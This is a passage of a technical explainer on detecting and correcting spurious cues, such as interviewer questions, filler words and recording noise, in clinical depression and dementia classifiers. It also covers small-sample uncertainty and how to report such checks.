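The Italian result is too large to be a coincidence. A macro-F1 of 0.98 corresponds to two or three errors among 116 people, compared with about 24 errors using the participants' words. The graph model's keywords pointed to questions about family, work and how the person had spent the last week.

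However, these questions may not fully explain the cue. ANDROIDS comes without transcripts, so Watawana and colleagues extracted the audio between the participant's turns and transcribed it automatically as the interviewer's speech. This audio can also contain pauses and background noise, which may leave artefacts in the transcripts. If recording conditions differed between the groups, these artefacts could account for some of the cue. The researchers acknowledge that transcription errors may affect the comparison.

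On DAIC-WOZ, the large advantage reported in 2024 for using the interviewer's words almost disappeared on the same 35 interviews and reversed on the test set. The researchers suggest that a model that reads words in context may sometimes be less prone to this shortcut than a keyword-based model. The graph model still did slightly better with the interviewer's words on the test set (0.62 versus 0.59).

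A simpler explanation is that the evaluation sets are too small. The published scores for each class make it possible to work out how many errors Longformer made:

| Evaluation | Errors from participant's words | Errors from interviewer's words |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, development set (35 interviews) | 9 | 5 |
| 2026, development set (35 interviews) | 9 | 8 |
| 2026, test set (47 interviews) | 12 | 16 |

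The gap in 2024 and the reversal in 2026 each amount to four interviews. Even if the two models disagreed on only these four, a split this one-sided would happen by chance one time in eight. The graph model's advantage in 2024 was one interview.

The way the researchers chose their settings adds to the uncertainty. In 2024, they tried 100 combinations of settings for each model and kept the one with the highest macro-F1, apparently on the same 35 interviews they used for the published result. If 100 models each had a true accuracy of 75 percent and made independent errors, a typical one would classify 26 of the 35 interviews correctly, but the best would probably get about 32. Real models make many of the same errors, so the gain from picking the best one is smaller, but it can easily exceed the differences in the table.

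Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, found similar instability on E-DAIC. They compared 96 model configurations by cross-validation and on the official test set of 56 people. The best configuration in cross-validation ranked twentieth on the test set, and the best on the test set ranked forty-first in cross-validation. When they resampled the test participants, the configuration that had ranked first on the test set did so again in only 32 percent of the resamples.

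Faulty records also matter more in small datasets. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) excludes ten DAIC-WOZ sessions for known problems, including missing interviewer turns and labels that do not match the questionnaire. In a set of 35 sessions, one or two like these could change which speaker's words seem more predictive.

For DAIC-WOZ, comparing Longformer with a trivial rule that labels nobody depressed is more informative than comparing its results on the two speakers' words. The rule is correct for 23 of the 35 development interviews. Longformer got 30 right from Ellie's words in 2024 and 27 in 2026, which suggests that her questions contain a cue. On the test set, the rule is right 33 times and Longformer only 31, and Longformer found just three of the 14 depressed participants. The evidence that Longformer can exploit Ellie's questions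 in new interviews is therefore weak, although the cue is easy to see in the transcripts.

### Are the follow-up questions spurious or informative?

The partial-input tests cannot show whether a model should be allowed to use the interviewer's turns, because an interviewer's behaviour can contain real clinical information. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* describes a study by Aldeneh and colleagues of telephone interviews with people who have bipolar disorder. The clinicians' way of speaking changed with the patient's mood, and features of the dialogue predicted mood episodes. Those clinicians were responding to how the patient was at the time, whereas Ellie's question about therapy mostly reflects the participant's past.

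The participants' own words raise a similar problem. Ishikawa and Duke had a language model find passages of E-DAIC interviews in which participants talked a lot about symptoms, and others in which they hardly mentioned them. For the same person, a text classifier's probability of depression was on average 0.42 higher for the passages about symptoms, while an audio classifier's output hardly changed. Ishikawa and Duke think the text classifier's behaviour may be valid, since talking about poor sleep or low mood is relevant to a diagnosis. But this behaviour does not support the claim that the model has discovered subtle signs of depression in how people talk.

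They also argue that the interviewer's turns are less of a problem for a model that has not been trained on the dataset's labels. They gave whole interviews to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and asked it to estimate the questionnaire score. Such a model cannot learn that a certain prompt happens to be common among depressed participants in this dataset. But it can still infer a past diagnosis from "How long ago were you diagnosed?" and use that in its estimate.

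An analyst could also help separate these possibilities by evaluating the model only on participants who heard the therapy question, so that its presence cannot distinguish them. Watawana and colleagues reproduce part of an interview with a control who heard this question and said they no longer went to therapy. If the model can distinguish such controls from depressed participants, it must use something else, such as the answer or the next question.

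The analyst could also evaluate the model only on people who have never been diagnosed. If the model does no better than chance on them, it probably depends on past diagnoses. Both comparisons need far more people than DAIC-WOZ provides, because its development set has only 12 depressed participants even before any are excluded.

### Testing on data from somewhere else

The analyst applies the finished model, without adjusting it, to data from another source. The new data must differ from the original data in the respect that the analyst suspects. E-DAIC would be a poor test of the therapy cue in DAIC-WOZ, because it keeps the same interview format. If the suspected cue is a transcriber's habit, it may be enough to have someone else transcribe the same recordings without knowing the diagnoses.

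Ishikawa and Duke tested a published model that detects depression from Chinese interviews. It had an F1 score of 0.95 on its own dataset but a macro-F1 of only 0.265 on 36 people from another Chinese dataset. Part of this drop has a simpler explanation than spurious cues. A model that puts all 36 people in the same class would also get 0.265 if 13 of them belonged there. On E-DAIC, the Chinese model's macro-F1 was 0.238, the score it would get by calling all 275 participants depressed.

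The model had therefore probably kept some ability to rank people while its threshold no longer fitted. AUROC measures this ability without depending on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen depressed person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The model's AUROC was 0.98 on its own data and 0.67 on the other Chinese dataset. This is a large drop, but with 36 people the estimate is rough. The datasets also differ in their interviews, participants and definitions of depression, any of which could contribute to the drop.

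A drop in performance therefore does not identify the cue. It is more informative to combine the change of data with the removal of the suspect. Here are invented accuracies for a model that may rely on "um":

| Transcripts | With "um" | Without "um" |
|---|---|---|
| Original clinic | 82% | 74% |
| Other clinic | 64% | 71% |

In this example, "um" raises the model's accuracy at the original clinic and lowers it at the other, which is strong evidence of a spurious cue. If removing "um" lowered accuracy equally at both clinics, the word might be a real marker of dementia, or the two transcribers might share a habit. If removing it made no difference at either clinic, the drop would have another cause. A difference of seven or eight points is only about four people in a test set of 48, so this comparison needs several hundred people to be convincing.

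### A cue in the recording itself

The interviewer also seems to matter in the dementia picture task. Pérez-Toro, Bayerl and colleagues (2021), in *Influence of the Interviewer on the Automatic Assessment of Alzheimer's Disease*, used 166 recordings from a successor to ADReSS. Classification was 78.3 percent accurate with the participants' words, 70.6 percent with the interviewers' words, and 77.8 percent with the sound of the interviewers' speech.

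They offer two explanations. Interviewers may adapt to people with dementia, and how much the interviewers spoke and how many turns they took did differ between the groups. Alternatively, the classifier may have picked up differences in the acoustic conditions. A text-based test could detect the interviewers' extra prompts but not the acoustic differences.

Liu and colleagues investigated the acoustic explanation in 2024 with the original Pitt recordings. They fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech model, on the participants' voices alone. When they then tested it on only the interviewers' voices, it predicted the participants' diagnoses with 83.1 percent accuracy. The same procedure gave 64.1 percent accuracy on a Mandarin dataset with the same picture task.

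The interviewers did not have dementia, so the model could not have detected the illness in their voices. They shared the room, equipment and background noise with the participants. Some of their clips may have come from the sessions used for training, in which case the model may partly have recognised individual recordings. That cue would also come from the recording rather than from dementia.

The researchers then removed all speech, which left no words for an explanation to score, and trained new models on the silences. Accuracy was 98.9 percent on the original Pitt recordings, 57.3 percent on the Mandarin recordings, and 56.7 percent on the ADReSS recordings, whose organisers had reduced the noise and evened out the volume. When Liu and colleagues cleaned the Pitt recordings in a similar way, accuracy on the silences fell to 63.1 percent. Accuracy on the full Pitt recordings fell from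 97.2 to 82 percent, but the same cleaning hardly changed the result for the full Mandarin recordings. This suggests that the cleaning mainly removed the spurious cue and not the signs of dementia.

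## Correcting the model and reporting the check

After confirming a cue, the analyst can correct the model in several ways. All of them cost something, and a dataset of about a hundred people makes most of the costs worse:

| Correction | Main cost in a small dataset |
|---|---|
| Delete or mask the cue | May also delete a real symptom |
| Remove a section or a speaker | Removes context that gives other words their meaning |
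| Drop or replace training examples until the cue is balanced | Fewer or less natural transcripts |
| Penalise reliance on listed words | Needs a complete list, and may change only the scores |
| Collect more data | Takes time, money and a new ethics review |
| Use a simpler model | Usually lower accuracy |

### Deleting and rebalancing

If the analyst deletes "um" from every transcript and retrains the model, it can't use the word, but it also loses that evidence of hesitation, which may be a symptom. Leaving out the interviewer's turns also removes useful information, since a patient's "yes" means little without the question. The clinic also has to make the same deletions in every new transcript, or the model will receive text unlike its training data.

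Rebalancing keeps the word but makes it uninformative. Suppose 14 of 54 patients and 3 of 54 controls say "um". To balance the word, the analyst could remove 11 of those patients, and then 11 controls to keep the groups equal. This drops 22 of the 108 transcripts, and the smaller sample will contain new chance associations.

Adding only a few counterexamples may not correct the model. When Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names in film reviews, a name still affected the model even when one in ten of the reviews containing it had the opposite label.

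The analyst can rewrite transcripts instead of dropping them, for example by having a language model add or remove fillers, but the rewriting may also change the symptoms. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, measured the effect of this kind of error with photographs of land birds and water birds. The background usually matched the type of bird, and replacing the backgrounds at random taught the classifier to ignore them. When 5 percent of the edited images also showed the wrong type of bird, accuracy on the hardest group of images fell from 93.4 to 63.4 percent. A clinician should therefore compare a random sample of rewritten transcripts with the originals before anyone trains on them.

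### Penalising reliance on a cue

Another approach leaves the text unchanged and adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

total loss = classification loss + λ × attribution loss

The attribution loss grows with the scores of the listed words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection* (2022) proposes this penalty as an alternative to masking, which might remove substantial information. The method updates its list of suspect words after every pass through the training data.

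The penalty acts on the scores, which may not reflect what the model uses. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) found that training can reduce such a penalty with little evidence that the model relies on different words. This happened when the scores came from only one part of the network, such as attention in the top layer. Scoring methods that follow information through most of the network did change the model's behaviour, but lowered its accuracy. The analyst should therefore test the corrected model by removing the cue, or at least by using a scoring method other than the one in the penalty.

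*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) describes a variant that randomly replaces spurious words during training. It also needs a list of those words in advance, and the list will omit any cue the analyst has missed.

Some cues are not single words. Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, tried to stop BERT from using differences between women's and men's speech. They fine-tuned one copy of the model to predict dementia and another to predict gender. In the dementia model, they then set to zero the weights that had changed most in both copies.

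In one test on the Pitt transcripts, most of the dementia examples came from men in the training set and from women in the test set. Masking reduced the gap in false alarm rates between men and women from 0.23 to 0.03. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the model ranks patients above controls, fell only from 0.83 to 0.80.

The small dataset makes this result uncertain. Each experiment used 750 examples drawn from only 290 transcripts, so many were duplicates. By the proportions the researchers describe, a test set of 150 would include only 12 or 13 healthy women, and one more false alarm among them would raise their false-alarm rate by about 8 percentage points. The researchers left out ADReSS because it was too small. The method also needs a label for the cue in every transcript, and datasets often include gender but rarely who transcribed each recording.

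### Training fewer parameters

A simpler model can learn fewer cues, and the analyst doesn't have to list them. One option is to freeze the pretrained language model and train only the classification layer, which for BERT means about 1,500 weights instead of 110 million. Chew and colleagues tried this on their Amazon reviews, where "book" and "movie" predicted the label in training:

| Training method | Accuracy where the cue holds | Accuracy on reviews with the words where the cue does not hold |
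|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Language model frozen | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| All parameters trainable, with a penalty for changing them | 95.3% | 91.3% |

Freezing the model lowered ordinary accuracy by 6.2 points but raised accuracy by 24 points where the cue failed. Penalising changes to the parameters worked better on both measures. However, these models were trained on thousands of reviews, so we don't know whether the penalty would work as well with 108 transcripts. The frozen model's two results still differed by 12 points, which shows that a frozen model can still learn a cue.

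### What changed in the Heidelberg study

Word scores can suggest the cause of an error without leading anyone to correct it. In *Clinical information extraction for Low-resource languages with Few-shot learning*, Richter-Pechanski, Wiesenbach and colleagues (2024) sorted paragraphs of German doctor's letters from the cardiology department of Heidelberg University Hospital into nine section types. With only 20 labelled training examples per section type, their model was 79.1 percent accurate on 9,675 paragraphs from 100 other letters. The researchers write that using Shapley values to choose a model and improve the training data raised accuracy to 84.3 percent.

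The first model was a German BERT that the researchers had trained further on 179,000 doctor's letters. They fine-tuned it on 20 examples per section type to fill a gap in a template with a word for the type. They then used its predictions on unlabelled paragraphs to train a final classifier. An ordinary classifier trained on the same examples was 48.6 percent accurate.

They examined one mistake closely. A sentence reporting that a patient had been admitted with an acute heart attack belonged to the summary section. The model assigned it to the medical history with a probability of 76.8 percent, and gave the summary only 18.2 percent. The Shapley values showed that common words and the codes for brackets had pushed the prediction towards medical history. The researchers then counted these tokens in the training examples:

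| Token | Medical history | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Codes for brackets | 11 | 5 |
| "erfolgte" (took place) | 8 | 6 |
| "Patient" | 7 | 5 |
| "Aufnahme" (admission) | 6 | 2 |

The counts match the direction of the scores, and a bracket is a convincing example of a spurious cue, but the differences in the counts are small. Even if the 16 counted brackets came from 16 different paragraphs, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The counts do not match the score for "Myokardinfarkt" (heart attack), which also pushed the prediction towards medical history although it appeared only in training examples from the summary section. The model may have learned this link in pretraining, or the score may be unfaithful.

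The researchers did not respond by removing brackets or replacing training examples. They used a larger model and gave it the paragraphs before and after the one it had to classify. These are the accuracies with 20 examples per type:

| | Paragraph alone | With neighbouring paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 79.1% | 80.5% |
| Larger model | 78.2% | 84.3% |

Using the larger model alone lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, and adding context alone raised it by 1.4. Both changes are smaller than the standard deviation of about 2.5 points between runs. Using both the larger model and context raised accuracy by 5.2 points, so nearly all of the gain depended on combining them. Adding context changes the data but does not correct the bracket cue, so the gain is not evidence that removing a cue helped.

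With context, the smaller model classified the heart attack sentence correctly, at a probability of 86.6 percent. However, the neighbouring paragraphs contributed 0.65 to this prediction and the sentence itself only 0.11. The preceding paragraph included the heading "Zusammenfassende Beurteilung" (summary assessment). The larger model's probability was 99.2 percent, and it relied somewhat more on the sentence, but still mostly on the neighbouring paragraphs.

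Using neighbouring text is reasonable, since a heading identifies what follows, but it also created new errors. The opening of a letter, which names the patient, usually comes just before the diagnoses. With neighbouring paragraphs included, the smaller model often mislabelled diagnoses as openings. The share of its "opening" labels that were correct fell from 98.2 to 48.1 percent. The researchers also wrote nine test examples with paragraphs in an unusual order, and the model wrongly labelled five of them as openings.

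The study's supplement describes one edit the researchers made. The first model often misclassified paragraphs with section headings, which were rare in the small training set. Of the medical history paragraphs it missed, 81 percent contained the word "Anamnese" (medical history). The researchers deleted common headings and retrained the larger model with context, which raised accuracy from 84.3 to 86.7 percent. But they also deleted the headings from the test letters, which may have made the test easier. They caution against comparing the two figures directly. They could have measured the edit's effect on training by testing both models on both versions of the letters.

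### Steering a model without naming the cue

*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, October 2026) presents a method for correcting predictions without retraining. The researchers applied it to language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answer "Yes" or "No" to questions about clinical notes. Their main data were hospital discharge summaries labelled for 16 diseases, with 243 to 598 summaries per disease. The prompt stated the patient's gender, which should not affect the diagnosis. Changing only this word changed Llama 3.1's answer in 25.1 percent of cases on average, and in 53.5 percent for hypertension.

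The method reads the model's preference at each layer by converting the layer's internal state into scores for the answer words. The margin m is the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". It compares an early layer, where the model first commits to an answer, with the final layer:

- If both layers favour the same answer and the margin has grown by more than a threshold τ, the method strengthens that answer.
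- If both favour "Yes" but the margin has not grown by more than τ, it pushes towards "No".
- Otherwise, it leaves the answer alone.

The correction changes the margin to

m′ = m + 2αe

where α sets the strength and e depends on the early margin. For example, with an early margin of 1.2, a final margin of 3.0 and a threshold of 0.5, the margin has grown enough, so e is 1.2. With α = 0.5, the method adds 1.2 to the margin when the model answers.

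On the discharge summaries, the method corrected 17.7 percent of Llama's errors but made 1.3 percent of its correct answers wrong. Because most answers were already correct, the net gain was 201 out of about 17,000 predictions, or just over one percentage point. The share of answers that changed with gender fell from 25.1 to 21.5 percent overall and from 53.5 to 38.0 percent for hypertension, but rose for two of the 16 diseases. The method also helped when models inferred drug use from mentions of alcohol or smoking. Removing these mentions changed 31.7 percent of the answers without the method and 16.8 percent with it.

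The user doesn't need to know the spurious cue or create altered training examples, but the task must have fixed answer words. The user also needs access to the model's layers and must have some labelled data to choose α and τ. A poor choice can do harm; on the drug-use task, every setting with α at 0.5 or below introduced more errors than it corrected. The researchers first chose their settings on the test data, then confirmed the results with settings chosen on a separate 30 percent of the documents.

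They did not test small fine-tuned classifiers. If such a classifier has learned to rely on "um", the cue may favour the same answer by a growing margin from the early layer to the last, and the method would then strengthen the spurious prediction.

### How removing one cue exposes another

After the analyst removes "um" and trains again, the model may come to rely more on another cue, such as "curtains" or transcript length.

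Correcting the model can also create errors if the remaining cues don't become stronger. Suppose a patient's real symptoms add 1.0 to the log-odds of dementia, "um" adds 1.5, and "okay" subtracts 2.0. The total is 0.5, so the model correctly predicts dementia. Without "um", nothing offsets the effect of "okay", which is also spurious, so the total falls to −1.0 and the model wrongly predicts no dementia.

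Alavi derives this effect in a simple linear model and also finds it in the bird photographs, which had a watermark as a second cue. Correcting for the background reduced accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on images where only the watermark was misleading. Correcting for the watermark reduced accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 percent on images where only the background was misleading. Even so, accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 66.5 percent to 93.4 after the background correction, to 85.8 after the watermark correction, and to 98.2 after both.

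Correcting all well-supported suspects together therefore makes sense. In Alavi's one test on text, training with all 12 kinds of rewriting gave 64.7 percent accuracy on a set of difficult sentence pairs. Training with a selection of the 12 gave at most 62.8 percent, and training with none gave 59.0 percent. But a clinical analyst who deletes every suspect from 108 transcripts may also delete much of the evidence of dementia.

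### Wearing out the test set

Each time the analyst tries a correction and looks at the test result, the test set becomes less useful. As with the 100 combinations of settings tried on DAIC-WOZ, the best of several results is partly due to luck. If ten corrected models each have a true accuracy of 80 percent and make independent errors, a typical one will get about 38 of the 48 test transcripts right, but the best could get about 42.

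Looking at explanations for test transcripts makes it easier to overfit to the test set. If "curtains" scores highly in three misclassified test transcripts, the analyst may delete the word and fix all three errors. Test accuracy then rises by six points, even though the word may never mislead the model about anyone else.

Richter-Pechanski and colleagues used the same 100 letters to choose their models and report the results. This probably matters less with thousands of test paragraphs than it would with 48 people, but they had no unused letters to confirm this. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that sorts chats with a German crisis line for young people by suicide risk. Training stopped when accuracy on the test set no longer improved, so the reported accuracy of 79 percent may be too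 high.

Cross-validation on the training data lets the analyst try corrections without opening the test set. With 108 transcripts in five parts, each model trains on about 86 and the analyst examines its predictions on the other 22 or so. After choosing a correction this way, the analyst can retest it in the following order:

1. **Fix the plan.** Write down the correction, the measures and the result that would count as success.
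2. **Train both versions.** Fine-tune the original and corrected models on the same patients with the same seeds, so that any difference comes from the correction.
3. **Test the old cue.** Add and remove "um" to see whether predictions still change. If the correction deletes "um" from every input, this test proves nothing, so go straight to the next step.
4. **Look for replacements.** Compute new word scores for the transcripts held out in cross-validation, and remove high-scoring words in groups.
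5. **Compare errors by group.** Count the errors separately for patients and controls, with and without the cue. An unchanged total can hide new errors in one group.
6. **Open the test set once.** Report the result even if the correction failed.
7. **Test at another clinic.** If the original cue came from a transcriber's habit, choose data that someone else transcribed.

If the analyst changes the model again after opening the test set, the next result needs new patients to be equally convincing.

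### What to report

A published list of top words is hard to assess without knowing how the analyst produced it. This is an invented example of the details that readers need:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| People in each group | Training: 54 patients, 54 controls. Test: 24 of each. One recording per person. |
| Explanation method and settings | Integrated Gradients for the log-odds of dementia; mask tokens as baseline; 300 steps |
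| Seeds | Ten, with the average and spread of each word's score |
| Words examined | 640, including 35 suspects listed before computing any scores |
| Who judged the words | Two neurologists, who saw each word in context but not its score; they agreed on 20 of 30 |
| Failed tests | In three of ten runs, deleting the top words had no more effect than deleting random words |
| Corrections tried | Four in cross-validation, one on the test set |

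The report should state how many words the analyst examined, because examining more words makes it more likely that some will look striking by chance. It should include failed tests, because an analyst who tries several methods and reports only the most plausible explanation has selected the result, even if every number is correct. It should also give the number of people whose data contributed to each word's score.

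### When the transcripts are private

Privacy can prevent researchers from publishing explanations of real text. Thomas and colleagues had 1,348 chats from people aged 14 to 25, many about suicidal thoughts. They published SHAP plots only for an invented conversation. For the real chats, they described the important language by category, such as self-references, negation, low self-esteem and absolutist words, and gave no scores or counts.

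The invented conversation shows how the model responds to one text, but readers can't tell from it whether the same words matter in real chats, how many young people used them, or whether the scores vary between training runs. Variation between runs matters because the researchers found that training was unstable and sensitive to the starting weights. They note that the language markers agree with earlier research, which makes the explanation plausible but does not show that it is faithful.

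Readers also can't check for spurious cues. The number of words differed significantly between the risk groups, so the model may have used the length of the chats. A greeting or stock phrase could have separated the groups without appearing in the invented conversation. The researchers completed two standard reporting checklists for medical AI, but readers still don't have access to the word scores.

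Researchers can publish more than this without releasing a transcript. They could report average scores and counts for words that at least, say, ten people used, along with the results of deletion and planted-cue tests. They could also report the accuracy of a model given only the length of each chat. The ten-person minimum would exclude rare words, which are the most likely to separate small groups by chance. An independent analyst with permission to read the chats could check those words and publish how many are suspect without listing them.
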